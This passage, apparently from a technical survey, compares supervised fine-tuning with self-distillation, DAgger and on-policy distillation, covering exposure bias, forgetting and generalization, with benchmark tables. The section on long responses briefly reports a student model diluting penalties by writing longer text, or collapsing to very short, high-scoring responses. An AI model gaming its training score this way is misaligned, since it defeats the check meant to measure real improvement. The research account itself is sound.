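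To tune for retention, the developer has to test old abilities after every trial run. Joshi and colleagues reduced this testing by using only three of their nine groups of tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests. These three led to the same choice of settings as all nine. Tuning for retention protects only abilities for which the developer has a test.

Most of the losses they saw were on tests that require the model to write something, such as code or a solution to a mathematics problem, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. This suggests that SFT disrupts how a model writes more than what it knows, which would make sense if much of the training pressure falls on wording. Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, reach a related conclusion using a mathematical model that treats reasoning as a path through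 a graph. In this setting, SFT changes the language model at every step of a demonstrated path, including trivial steps that are also needed for other tasks. Self-distillation with a hint about the important steps changes only those steps. The result assumes that tasks conflict only over the trivial steps.

### Rewriting demonstrations before training

A developer can also reduce the mismatch by changing the demonstrations. In 2024, Yang and colleagues proposed a form of self-distillation in which the model rewrites each demonstration in its own words and is then fine-tuned on the rewritten version. "One thus obtains twelve" might become "The answer is 12", which would cut the average loss per token from 3.51 to 0.27 without changing the result. The model can also introduce errors when it rewrites. A program can catch a changed number, but catching an error in a legal explanation takes someone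 who understands it.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep the original text and soften the targets instead. A slowly updated copy of the model sees the complete demonstration in its prompt and predicts each token in the demonstration. The student sees only the question and the preceding tokens, and learns to match the copy's probabilities. The copy can give the demonstration's next word a high probability and still leave some for other good words. Across four tasks, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B to 70.66%, compared with 68.91% for SFT. It barely helped that model retain earlier abilities. After training on software tools, its average on older tests fell from 64.39% to 59.72%, compared with 59.68% for SFT.

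MIXSD builds a new training text one token at a time. At each position, the starting model makes two predictions for the next token, both continuing the text built so far. One prediction is made with the correct answer in the prompt, and the other with only the question. MIXSD takes the token from the question-only prediction with probability $\lambda$ and from the other prediction otherwise. The student then trains on the finished text with the ordinary SFT loss.

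*MIXSD* tested this on invented facts about fictional people, places and organizations, so no model could have learned them beforehand. The table gives the percentage of facts recalled after training, followed by the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
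| SFT | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
| MIXSD, $\lambda=0$ | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| MIXSD, $\lambda=0.5$ | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |
| MIXSD, $\lambda=0.7$ | 71 / 36.1 | 85 / 79.9 | 73 / 70.8 |

With $\lambda=0$, every token comes from the informed model, so the method amounts to rewriting the demonstration in the model's own words. This preserved most of the larger models' abilities, but the smallest model forgot even more than with SFT, so rewriting alone does not reliably prevent forgetting. Mixing in uninformed tokens helped the smallest model much more, although it still lost over a quarter of its original score.

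The mixing also puts wrong names in some of the training texts, because the uninformed model can only guess at the new fact. The right name can still be the most common one, since the guesses are likely to differ from one another, but its share shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. This may be why recall fell to between 71% and 85% at $\lambda=0.7$. The method therefore trains the model on some false statements, and the recall figures do not measure whether this makes the model more likely to invent facts elsewhere.

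## Mistakes the demonstrator never makes

Teacher forcing trains a model only to continue the demonstrator's text. In use, the model continues its own output, so an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike anything in the demonstrations. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They use the term compounding error when one mistake makes later ones more likely.

Suppose the demonstrations include many worked multiplications, all correct. For 17 × 24, a demonstration might read "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". In use, the model writes 58 instead of 68. In every demonstration the next step is to add the two partial results, so the model continues with "340 + 58 = 398". The addition is correct, but the answer is wrong. A person who noticed the slip would fix it, but the demonstrator never slips, so the training data contain no example of fixing a wrong line. The training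 loss doesn't measure this failure either, because it is computed only on correct prefixes.

This can happen even if the model was already likely to write every demonstration, so it is a separate problem from improbable wording.

### How one slip spreads

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. To see why, let $T$ be the number of tokens in a response and $\varepsilon$ the chance of a slip at each token while the prefix is still correct. In the worst case, every token after the first slip is bad. A slip at position $t$ then spoils $T-t+1$ tokens, and the expected number of bad tokens is about

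$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon T(T+1)}{2}\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

If the model recovers at once, each slip spoils one token, and the expected number of spoiled tokens is $\varepsilon T$. With a slip rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 tokens, that number is 0.1, compared with 50 if the model never recovers. Only about one response in ten contains a slip, but without recovery the first slip ruins about half the response on average.

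The table uses the same slip rate. It also reflects that a response can go wrong only once, so the figures without recovery are slightly lower than the formula gives for 1,000 tokens and much lower for 10,000.

| Tokens in the response | Chance of at least one slip | Bad tokens without recovery | Bad tokens with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 48 | 0.1 |
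| 10,000 | 63% | 3,679 | 1 |

Most mistakes in text fall between these extremes. A misspelled word rarely affects the next paragraph, while a wrong number can affect every later line of a calculation.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the range between the extremes with a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. The learner's expected extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$. In the multiplication example, $u$ is small because a competent person could fix the wrong line straight away, but it may be very large if a software agent has just deleted a customer's files.

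However, $\varepsilon$ in this second bound is the error rate on the learner's own prefixes, which SFT does not measure. The learner, not just an expert, has to know how to recover from the mistake.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that gives the learner this practice:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
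2. The learner attempts the task itself.
3. The expert looks at each state the learner reached and labels it with the action the expert would take there.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new learner on the whole set.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the version that does best on validation data.

In the multiplication example, the expert would see the prefix ending in "17 × 4 = 58" and supply the next word, perhaps "Wait". The next learner is then trained on an example of what to do after a wrong line. This is still ordinary supervised learning, except that the prefixes come from a different source.

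The researchers tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track from which the kart could fall. Extra laps by the expert did not improve the ordinary imitator, since the laps were all similar and included no examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never included standing right next to an obstacle. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but it received labels for those positions and learned to get out.

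A third test, closer to language modelling, was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. Training with the correct previous letter (teacher forcing) gave 83.6% accuracy per letter, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain is modest, but the words averaged only about eight letters, so errors had little room to compound. The previous letter was also a small part of the input, which included an image of the current letter.

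DAgger requires the expert to name the next token after every prefix of the model's response. A 1,000-token response contains 1,000 prefixes, and the guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to the length of the task. No developer could pay people for that many labels. Motif Technologies corrected the failed actions of its preliminary model, which resembles one round of DAgger with labels only at the steps that mattered most.

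### When the quadratic penalty disappears

In the classical calculation, the slip rate stays the same as responses get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, SFT's logarithmic loss makes the slip rate fall with length.

A deterministic expert always writes the same token after the same prefix. Until the model first disagrees with this expert, the two have written identical text. A developer can therefore use the expert's own prefixes to measure the model's chance of failing to reproduce the expert's whole response. SFT directly raises the probability of that response. If the probability reaches 0.9, then 90% of the time the model will write exactly what the expert would have written, and compounding errors can affect only the other 10%.

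Foster and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $R$ the highest possible total score for a response, and $|\Pi|$ the number of different policies that the model can represent. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is no more than

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length $T$ does not appear. If a response is scored only as right or wrong, $R$ is 1 and length makes no difference. If every token earns a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

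This is compatible with the classical calculation. Suppose a certain number of 1,000-token demonstrations brings the chance of a slip anywhere in a response down to 10%, or about 0.0001 per token. By the new analysis, the same number of 2,000-token demonstrations also gives about a 10% chance over the longer response, which halves the rate per token. If the model never recovers from a slip, the expected number of bad tokens then doubles from 50 to 100, whereas with a fixed slip rate it would have quadrupled to 200. The rate falls because longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from, and a language model benefits from all of them because it uses the same weights at every position. If it had separate parameters for each position, the expected number of bad tokens would again grow quadratically with length.

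Under the same conditions, no method that queries the expert during training, including DAgger, can do better in general. But the model must be able to represent the expert's policy, and a small model imitating a mathematician who does half the work mentally may not be able to. If it can't, the result depends on how close it can get. The log loss keeps its advantage if the model can closely match the expert's probabilities for whole responses. If the model can only agree with the expert on most individual steps, Foster and colleagues derive an error bound for a simpler loss that counts disagreements, but this bound again grows with the square of the response length.

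Language also breaks the assumption of a deterministic expert, since a person who answers the same question twice rarely uses the same words. For such experts, the bound has a leading term proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the expected result. To halve this term, a developer needs four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert.

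A choice between "big" and "large" adds almost nothing to $\sigma^2$. If every token earns a point and the expert's choices have large consequences, $\sigma^2$ can reach $T^2$, and the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the length. If each choice has only a limited effect, the growth is linear. If only the final answer counts, $\sigma^2$ is at most 1 at any length. The worst-case quadratic growth also applies to DAgger and other interactive methods, so it is not a reason to prefer them.

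Foster and colleagues trained an expert network, recorded its behaviour, and then trained another network of the same design to imitate it. Lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably widen the gap between imitator and expert in a simulated walking task, and it slightly narrowed the gap in an Atari game. Longer sequences did hurt imitation when a small GPT-2-style model had to close brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert needing to be more complex for longer sequences. A rough measure of complexity based on the network's weights did rise with length.

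That explanation fits the theory. But brackets were the only language task, and the expert and imitator had identical networks, which guaranteed that the imitator could represent the expert. Developers can't assume this when the demonstrator is human. Foster and colleagues expect that imitation does cause instability in practice, and they describe a benefit of interaction that doesn't depend on length. An expert's first move may be very hard to imitate, even when it is easy to recover from a clumsy one. DAgger can then learn to recover without ever mastering the first move.

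### A teacher that grades the student's own text

DAgger becomes affordable for language when the expert is another model, because a model can give its probabilities for every token of an existing response in one pass. This is the basis of on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token given the student's prefix, and training raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. With $\pi$ as the student, the score of token $y_t$ is

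$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

At any prefix, the average score over tokens sampled from the student is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between the student and the teacher. It is called "reverse" because the samples come from the student instead of the teacher.

Suppose the student gives "58" a probability of 0.3 after "17 × 4 =" and the teacher gives it 0.001. The score is −5.7, a strong penalty. The student then completes "340 + 58 =" with "398", which the student might give a probability of 0.95 and the teacher 0.97, for a score of +0.02. The training therefore penalizes the line with the mistake and barely affects the correct addition, while RL with a single reward for the final answer would penalize both.

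Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) gives an example of this pattern, in which a student model is asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The student treats the question as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher model penalizes the words that begin this mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the text before it.

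The company's main experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model that had already gone through SFT on a stronger model's answers to 400,000 prompts. That model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME mathematics questions. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% using about 77,000 prompts. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. The table gives the number of arithmetic operations for each method.

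| Route to 70% | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 2 million prompts (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation after the first 400,000 | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Distillation took about a ninth of the compute of SFT if the teacher's answers for SFT already existed, and about a thirtieth if the developer had to generate them. Both ratios depend on the extrapolation, and the distillation row leaves out the SFT that came first.

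That SFT stage may be hard to skip, for the same reason as with RL. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a student model without the relevant knowledge almost never generates the right tokens, so the teacher can rarely reward them.

Thinking Machines Lab also cites figures from the Qwen team, who started from a similar SFT model that scored 55.0%. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. These totals exclude the compute used to produce the teacher. The test has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

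### Fine-tuning on a model's own answers

SFT can make a model worse even when it trains on the model's own responses, so the source of the prefixes is not the whole problem. Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-32B answer a set of chat prompts, then ran SFT on the unedited answers. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell at every practical learning rate.

The researchers' explanation is that a finite batch of samples never matches the model's probabilities exactly. If a model says "Certainly" half the time, a batch of ten answers may contain the word seven times, and training on that batch makes the word more likely. The remaining answers are then off-policy because they come from an earlier version of the model. On-policy distillation samples new answers at every step, and a fixed teacher pulls the student back after any random drift. The qualification about practical learning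 rates matters because researchers dispute how much forgetting comes from training settings.

A related experiment used on-policy distillation to recover some of the instruction-following ability a model had lost in training. The company trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and ordinary chat prompts, then raised the instruction-following score to 83%. The score on the documents also rose, to 41%, although this stage used none of them.

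### A demonstration as a hint

A developer who has demonstrations but no stronger model can use the student itself as the teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDFT, which Joshi and colleagues compared with SFT. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. A slowly updated copy of the student receives the question and a demonstration, presented in its prompt as an example response. The copy computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's.

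The demonstration is therefore never the text to imitate. If the student writes "17 × 4 = 58", the copy can assign "58" a low probability because its prompt contains the correct working. In the self-distillation of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, the prefixes still came from the demonstration.

SDFT works only if seeing the demonstration makes the copy a better model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether it does, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a task of choosing the right software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples on its own and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt. Copying the demonstration would also have produced a perfect score, so the researchers read 50 of the model's responses and found valid reasoning in all of them. The model with the demonstration in its prompt also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did, with a KL divergence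 of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

In their tests of new skills and new facts, models trained with SDFT learned more and forgot less than models trained with SFT. When one model was trained on three tasks in sequence, it got worse at each task under SFT once training on the next began, but kept its gains under SDFT. The advantage was less consistent when Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT for retention too.

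*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) replaces the demonstration with feedback on the student's attempt. Its method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), gives a copy of the student an error message, a failed test, or one of the student's own successful answers to the same question. In one example, the student wrote a function to list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was not to include n. With that feedback in its prompt, the copy assigned low probabilities to the few tokens that set the end of the range and left the probabilities of the other tokens almost unchanged.

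The researchers compared SDPO with GRPO, a form of RL, and with SFT on correct answers that the informed copy had written. They used Qwen3-8B and recent programming problems.

| Training | New programming problems | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| SFT on the informed copy's correct answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SFT did slightly better than GRPO on the new problems, but SDPO beat both while generating half as many answers as SFT. SDPO's teacher improves during training, while the SFT answers all came from the initial copy. This difference is unlikely to explain SDPO's advantage, because SDPO also reached 48.8% in a separate test with a frozen teacher. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the prefixes, though, because SDPO also trains on the teacher's probabilities for up to 100 possible tokens at each position,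 and versions with less detailed scores did worse.

Keeping the teacher too close to the student also hurts training. When Hübotter and colleagues used the student's latest weights for the teacher, without slowing its updates, the best score was only 36.1% and training eventually broke down.

### Prefixes the teacher would never write

On-policy distillation trains the student on text it generates itself, so it doesn't meet unfamiliar prefixes only after training, but the teacher has to judge text that it would not have written. Li Jiang makes this point in a June 2026 essay that has the same main title as the Thinking Machines post, *On-Policy Distillation*. After the incorrect "17 × 4 = 58", a teacher may give some probability to "Wait", which could begin a correction, and some to "340 +", which continues the calculation without fixing the error. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026),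 which Jiang co-wrote, describes this as a distribution with two peaks, and the student may learn from either.

The problem gets worse as the mistaken text gets longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had teachers complete students' mathematics solutions from various points. When the student's solution was heading for a wrong answer, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the text it had to continue got longer. The paper's remedy is to train on the whole response if the answer is right and on only the early part if it is wrong.

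Even a perfect teacher has difficulty showing the student how to recover. Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.99 after the wrong line. Training makes "Wait" more likely there, but the student's response still continues with "340 + 58", and all the later scores apply to that continuation, so the student isn't shown the rest of the correction. Jiang considers this a structural limit of scoring finished responses token by token. Repeated sampling should reduce the problem, because once the student has learned to write "Wait", the teacher can score what follows it in new responses. But the student then has to find each further step of the correction itself. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* instead has the teacher rewrite the failed response into a corrected one, keeping the useful parts, and trains the student on the result.

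*Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether on-policy distillation helps with problems that a student usually gets wrong. The researchers selected 1,034 competition problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved at most 75% of the time, and used the 4-billion-parameter version as the main teacher. All eight configurations in the analysis lowered accuracy, even though the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's during training. The same software raised a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics from 43.6% to 48.2%.

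The researchers calculate that eight declines out of eight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but this assumes the configurations were independent. Several shared a student and a 30-question test, so a lucky score for the untrained student would make all of them look worse. That student's score did vary, with repeated tests giving 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0%. Results also varied between three runs of one configuration, which changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The study is fairly good evidence that distillation did not help on these problems, and weaker evidence that it did harm. The successful comparison also used a different student and easier problems, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show that wrong prefixes caused the difference.

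### Long responses and long tasks

Response length can also distort the scores. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes two ways this happens when training uses the average score per token. A penalty of −5.7 for one wrong line lowers the average by 0.285 in a 20-token response but by less than 0.003 in a 2,000-token response, so a student can dilute the penalty by writing more. It can also stop after a few safe words that the teacher scores highly. In one run, the student ended up writing only extremely short responses that scored well.

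*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) avoids unreliable late scores by sampling only the first part of each response. This took much less compute than scoring whole responses and gave competitive results on mathematics benchmarks. The paper warns that the method may leave out behaviour that usually appears late in a response, such as checking the work or refusing a harmful request.

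A software agent's mistakes affect its environment as well as its text. If it edits the wrong file, every later test result reflects that edit. *DTDD* (2026) reports that errors compound in this way under on-policy distillation, and that training becomes unstable late in runs with long responses. In its method, the student writes until its probabilities differ too much from the teacher's, and then the teacher finishes the attempt. The student's part receives the usual token scores, while the teacher's part is a demonstration for SFT. This helps only if the teacher can recover from the student's position and the student can learn from what the teacher writes.

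### Finding a usable teacher

A developer can run SFT on finished answers from any model, but standard on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, and the teacher and student must use the same tokenizer. *Pass the Baton* (2026) mentions recent methods that relax each of these requirements, and describes on-policy distillation as now standard in post-training.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better teacher. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen base models on the same 50,000 mathematics problems with SFT, RL and different kinds of on-policy distillation. The table gives the change in mathematics accuracy, then the change on seven other tests, both in percentage points.

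| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference solutions | +9.79 / −4.50 | +14.93 / −2.88 | +16.00 / −2.83 |
| RL | +6.48 / +0.23 | +10.03 / +0.66 | +14.07 / +0.75 |
| Distillation from an RL-trained copy | +6.17 / −0.24 | +10.84 / +0.01 | +14.16 / +0.75 |
| Distillation from an SFT-trained copy | +2.21 / −2.72 | +8.88 / −2.15 | +13.02 / −4.14 |
| Distillation from the Qwen3-14B base model | −0.76 / −1.29 | +1.27 / +0.20 | +0.24 / −1.05 |
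| Self-distillation with reference solutions | −0.62 / −0.47 | +1.05 / +0.01 | −3.01 / −0.05 |

SFT produced the largest gains in mathematics on all three models, although it lowered the score of a fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Distilling from the larger base model barely improved these students. The best teacher was a copy of the student already trained with RL, but a developer who has that copy could use it directly. Distilling it makes sense mainly for combining several specialist models into one or restoring a lost ability.

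Self-distillation with reference solutions also taught the students very little. Shenfeld and colleagues had better results, but they started from a model that could already follow instructions. A base model may make poor use of a solution in its prompt. The results for SDPO are consistent with this, since its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

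Some problems are too hard for a model even when it is given the solution. Yang and colleagues gave their student model complete worked solutions to 57 problems that it had never solved, and it answered only 17.5% of them correctly. A copy of the student with the solution in its prompt would have been an unreliable teacher on the others.

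## Whether imitated behaviour carries over to new situations

A model can fit its demonstrations perfectly without learning the rule behind them. Suppose every training prompt for a card game states that a king counts as 10. A model that applies the stated rule has the same training loss as one that ignores it and always treats a king as 10. The two behave differently only when the rule changes. Researchers therefore test what a model has learned by changing something that stayed fixed during training.

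### New rules for a card game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known tests of this kind in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which accepts text and images, on two tasks.

In GeneralPoints, the model receives four cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included these values. With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 is a correct answer under the training rule. Under the new rule that sum is 27, and a correct answer is 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4.

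In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through images or descriptions of real city streets. The researchers trained it with compass directions such as "northeast" and tested it with relative ones such as "slightly left". They also changed the visual input, training the model on black cards and testing it on red ones, and training it in New York and testing it in other cities.

Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and used equal computation, one for more SFT and the other for RL. The figures are percentages of completed tasks, except those for new direction words, which are percentages of correct steps.

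| Change in the test | At the start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score, while further SFT lowered them all. The 1.3% score with new direction words is far below what random guessing among a handful of directions would achieve. The model was probably still answering with compass directions, rather than having forgotten how to navigate.

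The RL runs also relied on feedback from a checker. After a wrong attempt, the model received a description of the error and tried again. RL raised the text-only score under new card values by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round.

When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, without SFT first, it wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer, and every run failed. They attribute this to their base model, since DeepSeek had succeeded with RL alone on a different one. RL also could not restore performance under new rules when it started from a checkpoint overtrained with SFT, and the model kept applying the old rule.

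### When the prompt never changes

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The training prompts for Sokoban asked for the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", while some test prompts replaced these with numbers or letters. In most cases, accuracy on the changed prompts rose briefly during SFT and then fell to nearly zero.

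To find out why, the researchers built a fake version of the puzzle. Its prompt asked for numbers, but the program scoring the answers accepted only the original words. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time on the fake version, compared with 98% on the ordinary puzzle and 0% when the program required numbers. The model could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction about how to answer. A sentence that is identical in every prompt doesn't help predict which answer comes next, so SFT doesn't train the model to keep using it.

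Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions by replacing the four commands in each Sokoban example with random words and defining each word in the prompt. Software can do this at almost no cost, whereas demonstrations covering new subjects and tasks are expensive. Separately, they added a chain of thought to the demonstrations. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B in percent, with Sokoban in the first three columns and GeneralPoints in the last three.

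| Training | Original commands | Numbered commands | Larger grid, two boxes | Face cards worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT, chain of thought | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, chain of thought, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
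| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed commands, but they barely helped when face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, the rule change Chu and colleagues had tested. Those values require arithmetic with larger numbers than the training examples contained, and only the chain of thought made a difference. The paper's claim that varied prompts resolve the earlier failures is therefore too strong.

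The chains of thought came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on each task. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and kept the correct ones. The best SFT results came from imitating these responses. They are good evidence that SFT can pass on a method that works under new rules, but in this experiment a model first had to learn the method through RL.

The RL comparison was also uneven. With Llama 3.1 8B, RL reached only 43% on the original Sokoban puzzle, while SFT with a chain of thought reached 99%, so that run doesn't show RL at its best. On GeneralPoints with five cards instead of four, the same model scored 37% with RL and 23% with the best SFT version. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

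### Longer training, better solutions and stronger models

Transfer from one subject to another is harder. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then tested them on programming, science and general instructions. The solutions included long chains of thought, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers.

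After Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through the data, it was much better at mathematics, but its scores improved little on some other subjects and fell on instruction-following. An earlier study had found the same pattern and concluded that supervised fine-tuning transfers poorly. When Ren and colleagues kept training for eight passes, the scores that had fallen rose above their starting level. Early in training, the model wrote very long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, its responses became shorter and more accurate.

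The content of the demonstrations mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's final scores, in percent.

| Demonstrations | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
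| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown puzzles with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human solutions, which often skipped steps, made the model worse on every test in the table. Many earlier studies of SFT used this dataset, so some of their negative results may be due more to the data than to the method.

The Countdown result is the most informative, because puzzles that involve only simple arithmetic can't have taught the model any science or programming. But they contain many examples of trying an approach, checking it and going back. The model seems to have carried these habits over to other subjects, although it may already have had them and only started to use them more.

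Transfer also depended on the base model. Trained on the same mathematics data, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models gained less than the largest one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse. Its responses stayed long, which suggests that it had copied the length of the demonstrations without learning to reason better.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. SFT also had the advantage of training on solutions from a larger model.

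### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

During RL, a model typically trains on several of its own answers to each problem, while an SFT dataset often contains one answer per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this explains the difference in transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. RL raised its average score on twelve tests in other areas from 33.8 to 43.8.

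The SFT experiments varied both the source and the number of answers. Matching the number of answers used in RL took about 138,000 examples, 71% of which had wrong final answers.

| Who wrote the answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained copy of the student | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% the RL-trained copy, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

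The best SFT result matches RL. The paper calls it better, but the difference of 0.6 is about as large as its standard error, and the researchers did not repeat the training to measure variation between runs. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

SFT's match with RL depends on running RL first, as with the chains of thought in Lin and colleagues' work. SFT on the stronger model's answers alone achieved less than a third of RL's improvement.

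Part of RL's lead may come from the format of the answers. In the experiment with one answer per problem, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance, so the scoring software probably couldn't parse most of its answers. MMLU-Pro and an extended version of it account for over 70% of the gap between this model and the RL model. On the other ten tests, this model averages 41.7 and the RL model averages 44.7.

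Hou and colleagues suggest that more answers help because they include rarer ways of solving a problem. They had another model label the methods in each solution and found 138, from basic arithmetic to colouring arguments. When they removed solutions that used rare methods from the training data, the trained model used those methods less often. Its correct responses on MMLU-Pro used rare methods 40 times, compared with 108 when the training data included them.

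They also prove a version of this for a very small model. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each with its own clue in the prompt, and the SFT data mostly shows one of them. Each test prompt contains only one clue. SFT succeeds if the matching answer makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations, but gives that answer a probability of at most one half if its share is $1/K$ or less. RL learns all the answers about equally because it rewards them equally. However, the proof assumes that RL has the exact average reward, whereas in practice RL learns from samples and can miss a rare answer.

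*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions about the source of the data for models that read images. It compared SFT with GRPO, an RL method, on four Qwen models. SFT beat GRPO by about two points on the three weaker models, and GRPO was slightly ahead on the strongest. On visual tests that need little reasoning, the two were usually within two points. SFT preserved performance on these tests well when the training solutions came from the same family of models, but less well when they came from elsewhere.

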